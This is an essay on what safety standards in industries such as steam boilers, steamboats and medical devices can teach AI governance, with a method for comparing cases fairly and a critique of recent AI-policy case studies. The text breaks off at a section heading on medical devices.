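# Safety standards in other industries and what they can teach about AI: a comparative case-study approach

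## What is a safety standard, and how can it change a technology?

A safety standard is a written, shared requirement for how to make or run a product, process or organisation so that it does less harm. Boilers, cars, medical devices and chemicals all acquired such standards over the past two centuries, often after accidents. Companies and governments are now writing them for artificial intelligence, and researchers and policymakers have turned to the older industries to learn how standards affected both safety and the technology itself. A standard can push engineers towards a design they would not otherwise have chosen, and a new design or a new kind of accident can force people to rewrite the standard.

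A regulation is a legal rule that a public authority issues and enforces. Many safety standards have no legal force. An engineering society or trade association writes them, and firms follow them by choice. A guideline is weaker still. It gives advice, usually worded too loosely for anyone to test whether a firm has complied. An interoperability standard makes products fit together, so that a screw from one factory fits a nut from another. The same body may write several of these. When the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) first met in 1880, its founders discussed screw threads and the dimensions of pumps and valves, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. ASME issued its safety code for boilers more than thirty years later.

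That code also shows how a voluntary standard becomes binding when a law cites it. ASME reported that by the early 2000s, 49 of the 50 US states and every Canadian province had adopted parts of the code by law. The law often names a particular edition, so it falls behind when the code is revised. US federal rules for pipelines and liquefied gas plants cite older editions, so *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) compared the then-current text with the editions in force. The European Union ties standards to law more loosely. Its "harmonised standards" stay voluntary, but a firm that follows one is legally presumed to have met the matching law.

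### Kinds of standard

A prescriptive standard specifies the design or the part. For example, historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* describes an international standard, ISO 11540, that requires a hole in the top of a ballpoint pen's cap so that someone who swallows the cap is less likely to suffocate. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the design open. Standards for child-resistant medicine bottles often require that most of a panel of small children fail to open the bottle, but let the maker choose a cap that needs pushing, squeezing or lining up. A management-based standard requires a firm to find its own hazards, plan how to control them and document the plan. Under such a rule, a restaurant kitchen lists the points where food could go bad, picks a control for each, such as a fridge temperature or a cooking time, and keeps a log.

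An inspector can check a pen cap at a glance, but a rule that specifies parts becomes outdated as the parts change. A performance standard is only as good as its test. Volkswagen built diesel cars that detected when they were being tested for emissions and met the limits only during the test. With a management plan, the paperwork can be excellent even if nobody cleans the kitchen it covers.

Standards also differ in how far they go beyond current practice. A technology-forcing standard sets a requirement that existing technology cannot meet when the standard is adopted, like the American exhaust limits that led to the use of catalytic converters. A technology-following standard requires all firms to do what some already do. David Hart's review of research on environmental rules, *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), found that requirements to install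 the "best available" equipment tend to spread existing technology but give firms little reason to improve on it. Technology-forcing standards can also demand too much. California adopted a requirement for zero-emission cars in 1990, faced a decade of lobbying and lawsuits, and had to scale the requirement back.

The law can apply before a product is sold or after it causes harm. Under premarket review, an authority or its delegate must approve a product before anyone may sell it. Under liability, the firm sells first and pays later if a court holds it responsible for harm. In an interview for *Product Safety and Liability*, in the trade magazine In Compliance, machinery-safety consultant Doug Nix contrasts Europe, where most products need some assessment before sale, with North America, which relies more on the courts. Liability doesn't require anyone in government to know how to build the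 product, but it does require victims who sue and defendants who can pay.

### What a standard does to a technology

The obvious effects of a safety standard are cost and delay. In a 1992 essay reprinted in the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson describes Britain's early rules for high-voltage electricity. The rules required more insulation than safety needed and were blamed for slow electrification. British engineers replied that they also prevented fires and injuries. Industry forecasts are a poor guide to what a standard will cost. American power companies predicted bankruptcies when the government made them clean their chimney gases in the 1970s, but the equipment turned out to be inexpensive.

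A standard can also enlarge a market by giving buyers information they could not collect themselves. Buyers cannot judge a boiler's quality by looking at it, for example. Early in the twentieth century, each American state with a boiler law had its own stamp. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes a trade official who had seen a boiler with twenty-two of them. After 1919 the states' inspectors agreed on a common stamp, and ES Magazine's *Data Reports* notes that the common stamp encouraged sales across state lines.

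Rules can also redirect research. When new limits forced the manufacturer 3M to cut its solvent emissions by 90%, its engineers found water-based coatings that needed no solvent. Loose rules don't have this effect. American fuel-economy standards in the 1990s and 2000s were so loose that carmakers used better engines to make cars more powerful and heavier rather than to save fuel. Hart cites cross-country studies in which performance standards stimulated innovation more than other kinds of rule did, but the fuel-economy limits were performance standards too, so the form of a rule is not enough to ensure that it stimulates innovation.

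Safety standards can both deter new firms from entering an industry and attract them. Big firms can afford compliance specialists, and many studies find that regulation favours them. But standards also create a market for compliance, and new firms enter to serve it.

A less obvious effect of safety standards is that they can lock in an existing technology. In 1822 the engineer Antoine Pauwels built the world's largest gas-storage tank in the middle of Paris. The neighbours wanted it removed, but the government would have owed him heavy compensation, so it instead set safety rules that required monitoring devices, guide rods and materials that do not burn. The rules made the tank safer, but they also made similar tanks legal inside every city in France. Exemptions for existing products have a similar effect, since a chemical company whose old product is exempt has little reason to develop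 a safer one.

The Porter hypothesis, named after the business scholar Michael Porter, holds that well-designed environmental regulation can leave firms better off by pushing managers out of routine and into improvements that more than repay the cost of complying. Many economists object that if such improvements were available, competition would already have driven firms to make them. According to Hart, the evidence is mixed. Most economic studies do not find that firms end up ahead. Studies that follow managers' choices over several years often do find savings, though these may not cover the full cost of complying. The claim that regulation often prompts useful innovation is therefore reasonably well supported, but the claim that it pays for itself mostly isn't.

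The Collingridge dilemma comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what control it needs. By the time the harms are clear, factories, habits and livelihoods depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The main objection is that the dilemma overstates both problems, since people usually know something about the harms early on and can usually still control the technology later. A government can also choose rules that are easy to revise, which is close to what Collingridge himself advised. Steam boilers are a good test of the dilemma because France regulated them early and Britain late.

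### Steam boilers: the first rules

James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less fuel, but Watt opposed it because he expected explosions. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines, which led to explosions.

Engineers of the time knew a good deal about steam in the cylinder, but Leveson writes that they knew very little about how pressure built up in the boiler, what corrosion did to its plates, or why boilers burst. They fitted safety valves to let out excess steam and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions still kept increasing, partly because operators had good economic reasons to override the devices.

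Before the causes of boiler explosions were understood, people believed false theories about them. One held that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. Another held that water entering an overheated boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Between 1831 and 1836, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test these theories, including by blowing up boilers in a quarry. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) recounts that the water did not split, that injecting more of it lowered the pressure, and that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. False theories persisted despite these results. *Boiler Explosions*, a collection of old trade literature, includes an 1872 article that was still refuting the idea that electricity was to blame.

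France wrote its first rules before any of these experiments, and before a boiler had exploded on its soil. In 1823 the interior minister, hearing of explosions abroad, banned high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists protested, and the Academy of Sciences devised a compromise: a safety valve out of the workers' reach, and two plates of an alloy that would melt at the temperature matching the maximum pressure. In 1828 came a formula for the wall, which Fressoz believes to be the first equation that defined the legal shape of a technical object:

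t = 0.018 d (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. The force pulling a cylinder apart grows with its diameter and with the difference between the pressure inside and outside, which is n − 1. The formula then adds a flat 3 millimetres. At five atmospheres, a boiler one metre across therefore needed 10.2 millimetres of metal, and a tube ten centimetres across needed 3.7.

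The formula included a safety factor of ten, meaning that on paper the boiler could take ten times its working load. The margin was meant to cover years of wear, because the state's mining engineers could inspect boilers only once a year, and only from the outside. Local engineers were unimpressed, and the industrial society of Mulhouse refused to apply the decree strictly because locking up the second safety valve made it impossible to check whether the valve had stuck.

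### Britain's choice

Parliament considered a standard for steamboat boilers in 1817 and rejected it. Britain already had thousands of boilers, while France had only about two hundred steam engines at the start of the 1820s. Applying a rule to all of Britain's boilers seemed impractical, and exempting the old ones would have seemed unfair to anyone buying a new one. Owners argued that they had every reason to avoid explosions and that any fixed rule would soon be obsolete. Britain did not regulate industrial boilers until 1902. The contrast with France is a nearly pure example of Collingridge's dilemma, because having so little steam power allowed France to act early but also gave it almost no experience to act on.

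In the meantime, Britain got boiler inspections. In 1854, with the government threatening to impose standards, the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester industrialists founded an association that sent an engineer to inspect each member's boilers five times a year. Fairbairn refused to offer insurance because he feared it would make owners careless. His chief engineer left in 1859 to sell insurance through a new company, which covered more than 10,000 boilers by 1865, while the association still had fewer than 2,000. Fairbairn's fear seems to have been misplaced, since 17 of the 20 shillings the company charged per boiler each year paid for inspection and only 3 for the insurance.

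In the 1860s, about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both Britain and France. Among British boilers that insurers inspected, the figure was about 2. Some of that gap must exist because owners who paid for inspection were probably more careful already. Nobody had an exact count of British boilers, so the British rates are also uncertain. But total explosions in Britain also fell from the 1870s while the use of steam grew, which is harder to explain by careful owners choosing inspection. The insurers had come to believe that wear caused most explosions, and a thick wall only postpones failure from wear. France dropped its thickness rule in 1865 and in 1880 required a yearly inspection inside and out. So it was still possible to control boilers late in their development and to correct an early rule.

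The French rule did affect boiler design. After 1850 Julien Belleville developed a boiler that heated water inside narrow tubes instead of in a wide shell with the fire running through it. The 1828 formula allowed narrow tubes to have thin walls, and Fressoz cautiously suggests that the rule played an important part in the invention. The Royal Navy chose Belleville's boilers for its cruisers in the 1890s. British boilers were 30 to 40 percent cheaper than French ones in 1860, but French makers attributed the difference to the price of materials and the scale of British workshops.

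### The American explosions

Congress passed two laws for steamboats on the same American rivers, so their approaches can be compared. The act of 1838 relied mainly on liability and treated a boiler explosion as evidence of negligence. It also required inspections, but Congress set no criteria for them, and the owner paid the inspector $5. Few victims sued, in part because many owners had no money to pay them. The act of 1852 required a yearly test of the boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, licensed engineers, a locked safety valve, and boiler plates stamped with the quality of the iron.

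Langlois and colleagues compared explosions per million person-miles from 1825 to 1860, controlling for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 act, but the 1852 act was associated with a fall of roughly 65%. Travel had already been getting safer for decades, through better gauges, pumps that kept feeding the boiler while a boat stood at the dock, and wider knowledge of how steam behaves. When they extended the trend from before the 1852 act, the projected explosion rate was more than four times the actual rate for 1853 but less than twice the actual rate for 1860. The law seems to have brought forward, by at least seven years, an improvement that was already under way. The paper is a first draft, and the timing is uncertain because assuming the change came in 1854 or 1856 also gives a significant, though weaker, result.

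As part of the new regime, the Treasury Department also introduced a patented safety guard. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats the guard as a failure that set working engineers against the inspection service.

The federal law did not cover factory boilers. Between 1882 and 1892, the United States had 20 explosions for every 10,000 boilers, compared with 4.9 in the United Kingdom, 4.8 in France and 2.2 in Germany. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, an American insurer, had existed since the 1860s but did not win enough customers to reduce the risk as its British counterparts had. It wrote specifications in 1888, and the boiler makers' association adopted them a year later.

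### The crack nobody could see

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Hartford had insured and inspected the boiler since 1891, and an inspector who went inside it less than three months before the explosion found no defect. The water level was fine and the safety plug had not melted. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in Hartford's magazine The Locomotive, blamed a crack hidden where two plates overlapped, which no known test could have found. Hartford had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but state inspectors and other insurance inspectors testified to the same danger at the inquest. In 1897, American Machinist had already carried an account of a similar explosion in a boiler only four years old.

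*Lap Joint Explosions*, written by two engineers in Sydney after a pair of explosions there, explains that the pull in one overlapping plate does not line up with the pull in the other, so the joint bends whenever the pressure changes. For plates of thickness t and width b under a pull P, the direct stress is P/(bt). The pull acts half a thickness off centre, which adds a bending stress of 3P/(bt) at the surface, so the total is about four times what a simple calculation gives. A boiler with a nominal safety factor of five therefore had a margin of little more than one along the edge of the joint.

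They also showed that the damage is hard to see. One boiler had failed along a lap joint. They examined the matching joint on its other side for two hours, knowing what to look for, and found only one faint groove. A hydraulic press then revealed that the plate had cracked from end to end and almost all the way through. They concluded that high-pressure proof tests would mostly make such cracks worse, which is a problem for the 1852 act because its central remedy was a pressure test.

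More inspection could not fix this, because there was nothing for inspectors to see. The joint had to change, and that took a prescriptive rule. A safer design, the butt joint, was already on sale. Its plates meet edge to edge under a cover strip, so the pull runs nearly straight. By the time the Sydney engineers wrote, some American states had passed laws against lap joints in new boilers, though perhaps three-quarters of boilers in use still had them.

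Massachusetts endorsed a short set of boiler rules after the Brockton explosion, and in 1911 ASME formed a committee to write a uniform code. Its members included professors, an insurance engineer, an iron and steel producer and two boiler manufacturers. Leveson warns that manufacturers who help to draft a standard sometimes weaken it. In this case, some of the industry fought the code from outside the committee, objecting to limits on pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer denounced it as "propaganda for state control of boiler design". The first edition, dated 1914, had 114 small pages.

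The code has changed with the technology since then. In the 1930s makers began to weld boiler drums and X-ray the welds, and the first code-certified welded drum was made that decade. A welded seam has no overlap that could hide a crack. By 2001 the code ran to more than 16,000 pages. The safety margins have shrunk. The French formula of 1828 used a safety factor of ten, Fairbairn's association recommended five, and ASME has since lowered its own from 4 to 3.5.

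## How can cases from other industries be compared fairly?

A policymaker who borrows a single episode from boilers, aviation or medicine can find support for almost any rule on AI. Even among boiler cases, someone who knew only about the Brockton explosion might conclude that inspection does little and that governments should dictate designs, while someone who knew only about Manchester's boiler inspectors would probably conclude the reverse.

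Political scientists faced the same problem when comparing wars. In the 1970s, Alexander George and others developed a method called structured, focused comparison, partly to discourage leaders from relying on a single past crisis to handle a new one. George and Bennett explain in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison* that the method is structured because the researcher asks the same general questions about every case, and focused because the researcher leaves out whatever isn't relevant to those questions.

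### The same questions for every case

A study starts with a research question and a decision about what the cases are examples of. The Cuban missile crisis has been used as an example of deterrence, of negotiation and of how a leader's personality affects decisions. The American boiler code could serve as an example of an industry writing its own rules, or of legislatures adopting rules that somebody else wrote. Each use would need different evidence and different comparison cases. Narrow classes of cases usually work better than wide ones. "Regulation" is too wide to compare, but "compulsory product standards adopted after a fatal accident" might be narrow enough.

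The researcher then picks cases that help to answer the question. George and Bennett warn against picking cases because they are interesting or well documented, which rules out many popular examples. The researcher also has to decide how to describe outcomes. George and Richard Smoke, in their work on deterrence, found "success" and "failure" too crude, because deterrence failed in several ways, each with different causes. These labels can also be too crude for safety standards. The American steamboat act of 1852, for example, seems to have sped up an improvement that was already under way, which neither label describes well.

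The next step is to choose questions that can be asked of every case. "Who checks compliance, and who pays them?" works for any industry, unlike "Why did Hartford's inspector miss the crack?", which applies to only one explosion. Studies with several authors often fail to ask the same questions throughout. George and Bennett describe a book on political opposition in Western democracies whose contributors each took their own approach, so the organiser had to work out in the last chapters what their findings had in common. The editors of a later study, on how the US Senate ratifies arms-control treaties, watched their authors closely and stepped in when a chapter strayed from the guidelines.

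Within each case, the researcher traces the process by following the chain of events from the supposed cause to the outcome and looking for evidence of each link. For example, insured British boilers exploded less often than others, which could be because they were inspected or because their owners were more careful. If inspection made the difference, the inspectors' reports should show that they kept finding corroded plates and that owners replaced them. If careful owners made the difference, most boilers should have been in good order at their first inspection.

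George and Bennett advise testing every explanation that scholars or participants have proposed, as well as the researcher's favourite. Each explanation has to be tested on evidence other than the evidence that suggested it, though this can come from the same case. Before opening an archive, for example, a researcher can write down what it should contain if the explanation is right. Sometimes two explanations survive, and the researcher should then keep both. They may also explain different things. The Brockton explosion helps explain when Massachusetts acted on boilers, while the safer joint already on sale helps explain why states could ban the old one.

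Generalising from a case requires judging which details matter. George and Bennett imagine a decision that depended on one participant missing a meeting because of a cold. A theory of organisations may need to cover the absence of an important person, but it does not need to cover colds. If the researcher keeps every such detail, each case has its own explanation and the cases cannot be compared.

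### Eight cases and thirty-two combinations

John Stuart Mill set out the logic of comparing cases in *A System of Logic* in 1843. In his method of agreement, the researcher looks for cases that share an outcome and only one other feature, which is then the likely cause. To use George and Bennett's example, if teenagers are difficult in both industrial and tribal societies, their stage of development probably matters more than how their parents raised them. In Mill's method of difference, the researcher looks for cases that are alike in everything except one feature and the outcome. Steamboats on the same rivers before and after 1852 come fairly close to meeting this condition, though boats were also getting better gauges and pumps in those years.

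Mill knew that an overlooked factor could spoil either inference. Even with no overlooked factors, a handful of cases cannot do what his methods require. Suppose five yes-or-no factors might decide whether a standard improves safety:

- whether a disaster came first
- whether the industry wrote the standard
- whether the standard prescribes a design
- whether outsiders check compliance
- whether a safer alternative was already on sale

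These five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways. A study of eight industries can observe at most eight of the combinations, which leaves at least 24 unobserved. If every combination might have its own result, each unobserved one could have either of two results, so at least 2²⁴ theories, or nearly 17 million, would fit all eight cases. A researcher can reduce that number by assuming that each factor has a separate effect, but the cases do not show that this assumption is true.

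Clean pairs for the method of difference are also scarce. Eight cases make 28 pairs. If each factor were equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the others, on average fewer than one pair would differ in, say, outside checking and in nothing else. The method of agreement does badly with very few cases. Under the same assumption, three industries with the same outcome have about an even chance of all having at least one of five irrelevant factors by luck. With eight industries, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Real industries are harder to compare, though, because their features tend to occur together. Strict testing before sale often follows a famous disaster, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the testing from that of the fear the disaster caused.

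The choice of cases can make these problems much better or worse. Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, measured how much by simulation. They generated artificial cases from a simple equation:

y = βx + γz + ε

For safety standards, y could be the number of deaths, x the strictness of the standard, z some other influence such as national wealth, and ε chance. The true effect of strictness is β. A researcher who compares two cases estimates it by dividing the difference in y by the difference in x, which works out as:

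(y₁ − y₂)/(x₁ − x₂) = β + γ(z₁ − z₂)/(x₁ − x₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂)/(x₁ − x₂)

The two terms after β are errors. Both shrink as the difference in x between the two cases grows, and the one with γ disappears when the cases have the same z. If chance alone makes the outcomes differ by 1, the estimate is off by 2 when the cases differ in strictness by 0.5, but by only 0.25 when they differ by 4.

Plümper and colleagues tested eleven rules for choosing two cases, using a thousand simulated samples for each set of conditions. The best rule came almost a hundred times closer to the true effect than the worst. They advise choosing cases that differ as much as possible in the suspected cause and as little as possible in everything else. The catalytic converter and the airbag are close to such a pair, since American regulators pushed the same carmakers to adopt both at about the same time. Even the best rules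 became less reliable when the outcome was a yes or no, or when the suspected cause was correlated with the other influences. The simulated researcher also knew the values of those other influences for every case before choosing, which a historian of chemical regulation seldom does.

Random selection works well for large surveys, but Seawright and Gerring's *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (2008) warns that a very small random sample can easily misrepresent the population it came from. A deliberately chosen pair is often a reasonable compromise. Gisselquist's *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* argues that two cases leave room for the detail that process tracing needs while still letting the researcher hold something constant.

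### Selection, survivorship and hindsight

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they turned out a certain way and then looking for what they have in common. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how this can undermine a respected theory. Scholars of economic development had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which grew fast. Governments in all five kept workers under tight control, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

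Geddes scored developing countries from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for banned or state-run unions or severe violence against workers. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In a wider sample that included slow-growing countries, they accounted for 7 percent, and the relationship was slightly negative. The wider sample lacked the pattern that had made the theory that repression helps growth look obvious, because plenty of stagnant countries had repressed their unions too. Geddes pointed out that such a simple test could not disprove the theory, since some other factor might be hiding a real effect.

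Someone studying safety would make the same mistake by looking only at industries with excellent records. If all of them have an independent regulator, that is little evidence that regulators improve safety until we check whether the industries with poor records have one too.

Some methodologists think warnings about selection bias go too far. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accept that the bias is a danger in qualitative work but argue that critics often misjudge it because they disagree with the original researcher about what the outcome is and which cases belong in the comparison. Successful cases alone can also settle some questions. If one industry became safe without outside inspection, outside inspection is not necessary for safety, however the researcher chose that industry.

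Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias in which the failures are no longer visible. *Selecting on the Dependent Variable*, a chapter of teaching material on data analysis, gives the example of people who reach 100 and regularly take vitamins. We can't learn anything about vitamins from them without also counting the people who took vitamins and died at 60. Histories of safety standards have the same bias. The common boiler stamp had a centenary history, and ASME has written about its own code, but fewer people have a reason to write the history of a safety device that the Treasury promoted and steamboat engineers hated.

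Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was. An account of a similar boiler explosion appeared in American Machinist eight years before the Brockton explosion, and today it looks like an ignored warning. But readers at the time had seen many explanations of boiler explosions, including hydrogen and electricity, and most were wrong. To judge fairly whether a regulator acted too late, a researcher has to collect the warnings that proved false as well as the one that came true.

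### Paid case studies

People working on AI governance began to use case studies seriously in the early 2020s. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, publicly offered to pay people to study standards in other industries. People working on AI standards disagreed about who should write them and whether companies should have to accept outside evaluators, and he thought other industries had already tried many of the possible answers. Standards also seemed to take a very long time to develop, and he hoped that learning from earlier ones would speed up the process for AI. The usual offer, funded by Open Philanthropy, was at least $75 an hour for up to 50 hours, or up to $3,750 per study at the basic rate, and authors did not need to be experts.

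Karnofsky wanted each study to explain precisely how the standard worked, then cover its history. He asked whether the standard came before or after the harm, who revised it, and what part activists and companies played. Many of his questions were about who carried out audits, how much access the auditors got, and how they avoided being fooled. He also asked what compliance cost, what happened to a company that stopped complying, and whether a voluntary standard had influenced later law. He preferred high-stakes standards that call for judgement over ones an inspector can check against a list. He wanted studies of failures as well as successes, and suggested bond credit ratings, which had led supposedly cautious institutions to take on too much risk.

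He wrote the pilot himself, on farm animal welfare, based on a conversation with Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject. It described several competing standards. Some matched what the industry already did, and nearly every producer followed them. Independent charities ran stricter ones that fewer producers joined. Standard-setters tended to keep participation at about the same level when they revised a standard, so the first draft could determine how ambitious it was for years. Bollard believed that pressure from activists had persuaded many companies to accept higher standards. He also thought that companies had reasons to comply even without audits, since a whistleblower could expose a false claim and the company might then face a fraud case. These are useful hypotheses, but they rely on the account of one person, who works on the activists' side.

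A year later Karnofsky (2024), in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*, reported that the call had produced several dozen studies, which he had found informative. He had hoped to write up what he learned, but it was taking so long that he published a list of links instead, without a comparison. Comparing the studies would have been difficult because he had allowed authors to skip some of his questions. One question was whether voluntary standards often shape later law. Because he had said he was especially interested in standards that had done so, the collection can show how this happens but can't establish how often.

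### A search of the American government

Most early case studies for AI covered industries that the researchers happened to think of. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to search for cases instead of relying on intuition. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, they scored US federal agencies on six features that seemed important for a regulator of advanced AI.

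| Feature | Measure | Highest scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Number of binding words, such as "shall" and "must", in the agency's regulations | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then the tax service | Says nothing about enforcement |
| Expertise | Share of staff with a doctorate | National Science Foundation, 37%; Federal Reserve, 19%; EPA, 13% | Leaves out advisers from outside the agency |
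| Enforcement against powerful companies | Large fines since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500 share index | Securities and Exchange Commission, then the EPA | Leaves out penalties other than fines |
| Risk assessment | Number of terms such as "risk analysis" in the regulations | Federal Reserve, 1,165; EPA, 409 | Frequent words need not mean frequent practice |
| Uncertainty | Number of terms such as "sensitivity analysis" | EPA, 94; Securities and Exchange Commission, 33 | Very few terms to count |
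| Tail risk | Number of terms such as "catastrophic risk" | None: IAPS discarded the results | Experts could not agree on the terms |

The EPA reached at least the 95th percentile on all five features IAPS kept. It scored 1 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, followed by the Federal Reserve at 0.54. The average agency scored 0.03. Six of the eight highest-scoring regulators IAPS selected were financial. Anderson-Samways and colleagues presented the results as suggestions for further study and did not endorse any agency's approach.

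Counting restrictive words is a poor way to measure how demanding a regulator is. The Agricultural Marketing Service, which among other things sets quality grades for food, scored more than two and a half times as high as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Long, prescriptive rules score higher on this measure. Yet a performance standard may need only one "must" to set a limit that no existing product can meet, and a management-based standard can lead a factory to hire many safety engineers without specifying a single part. Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only a proxy and that more restrictions are not always better. They cite one study in which heavily regulated facilities did more to prevent pollution, but this is weak support for comparing industries as different as nuclear power and food.

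The financial regulators' high scores for risk assessment should also be discounted somewhat. The search terms included "risk-weighted" and similar forms, which bank rules use constantly because they base a bank's required capital on its risk-weighted assets. The three regulations with the most hits were all rules on bank capital. A bank that multiplies a loan by a percentage from a table is assessing risk in some sense, but this has little in common with finding out what a new AI system can do.

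IAPS checked its scores against interviews with five experts on federal regulation, and the two only partly agreed. All five experts said the EPA relies on risk assessment. Two thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled uncertainty well, yet its regulations contained none of the uncertainty terms. Three praised enforcement by the Department of Transportation, which scored only in the 36th percentile. Fines are a misleading measure of enforcement because an agency may use other penalties. The FDA, for example, usually makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them.

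The discarded measure, tail risk, was the one closest to the worst fears about AI. A tail risk is a very unlikely and very harmful event, such as a reactor meltdown. When experts judged whether each search term captured the idea, they agreed on only 46 percent of the terms, no better than chance. Two of the five interviewees said that no agency explicitly tries to deal with such risks, while others named the EPA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Department of Homeland Security. So the ranking does not show which regulators are good at preventing rare catastrophes.

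The search avoided selection on the outcome because IAPS chose agencies for their characteristics, not for how safe their industries became. But it kept only agencies near the top of the scale. To learn whether expertise or tough enforcement makes an industry safer, a researcher would also need agencies from the bottom.

### Who chooses the cases

Three other comparisons relied on experts. The earliest, *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), came out of five workshop sessions run jointly in 2022 by two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Invited speakers gave talks on banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices to a group from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. The organisers wanted to know how long each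 step in making a standard took and who had to be involved. Speakers on workplace safety said that a new federal rule goes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years. The speaker on banking said that when a standard allows a range of debt, banks typically choose the most it permits.

The participants identified common themes in the last session. The report's main conclusions were that AI standards should account for risks that spread between connected systems, and that testing should become stricter as risk rises and be repeated when a system changes. It also recommended helping smaller firms comply, giving third parties a larger role, and checking regularly whether standards work. A workshop collects experience quickly, but it doesn't require participants to trace a process or rule out rival explanations.

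Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, came closer to structured, focused comparison. Their employer, the Ada Lovelace Institute, is a British research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society. It commissioned case studies of British regulation in pharmaceuticals, finance and climate policy, based on 28 interviews and three roundtables, and put the same five questions to each:

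- What is the regulation meant to achieve?
- Which mechanisms do regulators use?
- How has regulation created public benefit?
- Who along the supply chain bears liability and the cost of compliance?
- How have limits on access affected research and the size of the market?

Davies and Smakman concluded that AI needs independent regulators with legal powers and enough money, monitoring after release, and a way for people to get redress. They chose the three fields partly because politicians and journalists had already proposed them as models for AI, which favours famous cases. Climate policy is also hard to compare with the other two fields, because Britain's Climate Change Act binds the government but places no duties on companies. It therefore offers little evidence about how a firm responds to a safety standard.

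Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) has the broadest scope. In December 2024, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI brought together outside experts to write case studies of civil aviation, cybersecurity, bank stress tests, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. The main finding was that every system of testing involves trade-offs between aims such as safety, efficiency and innovation. The experts also agreed that early choices are hard to undo. This is partly true of boilers, since France dropped its formula for boiler walls, but only after 37 years. Strict testing before release gave strong assurance but was expensive and slow to adapt. In cybersecurity and banking, testing was used more to reveal risks than to trigger penalties.

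Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it would have to obey the rules that its study might inspire. The experts were independent, and nothing suggests that the company told them what to write. But a sponsor can also influence a comparison by choosing the fields and the question. If the question is how to design tests, the answers will be about the costs and benefits of tests, and a finding that safety involves trade-offs suits a company that faces regulation. It is also hard to imagine a set of industries that would have refuted that finding.

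Research institutes also have preferences. Davies and Smakman found that giving regulators a second duty to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without much public benefit. Their study and Microsoft's both covered pharmaceuticals and finance, but Davies and Smakman warned against mixing aims, while Microsoft's study concluded that it was necessary to balance them. Davies and Smakman also concluded that voluntary schemes are no substitute for public oversight, but all three of their cases were systems that Parliament had created by law. The CSET workshops included a voluntary green building standard that builders had widely adopted, and the workshop report found a useful role for governance without regulation. In both studies, the conclusion about voluntary standards matches the kind of case the organisers picked.

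None of the three studies included tobacco, asbestos or leaded petrol, where companies spent decades disputing or hiding evidence of harm. Those cases would be uncomfortable for an AI company, but the think tanks left them out as well. A sponsor could make the selection fairer by publishing its rule for choosing cases before anyone writes the case studies, and by letting a critic add one or two.

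### Six questions for any industry

A fair comparison of safety standards needs questions that fit a pacemaker as well as a pesticide, and that cover the effects on the technology as well as on safety. Six are enough for most purposes:

1. **What triggered the standard?** The trigger may be a disaster, a scientific finding or, as in France in 1823, news of accidents abroad. The date matters too, given the Collingridge dilemma.
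2. **Who wrote it?** Manufacturers know the most about a product and often have the most to lose from a strict rule, so it helps to know who else was in the room.
3. **What form did it take?** It may be prescriptive, performance-based or management-based, and it may force new technology or follow what firms already do.
4. **How did anyone check compliance?** The answer should cover who paid the inspectors, what they could see and what happened to firms that failed.
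5. **What did it do to the technology?** Engineers may have invented something new, spread an existing design, or kept an old one alive because the rules favoured it.
6. **What did it do to safety?** The right comparison is with what would have happened without the standard. A fall in deaths is weak evidence if deaths were already falling.

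## What did approval before sale do to medical devices?

Medical devices suit these six questions unusually well because US law sorts them into classes, and the government has moved some kinds of device from one class to another. Economists can therefore compare similar products under stricter and looser rules, which is seldom possible with boilers.

### How Congress came to regulate devices

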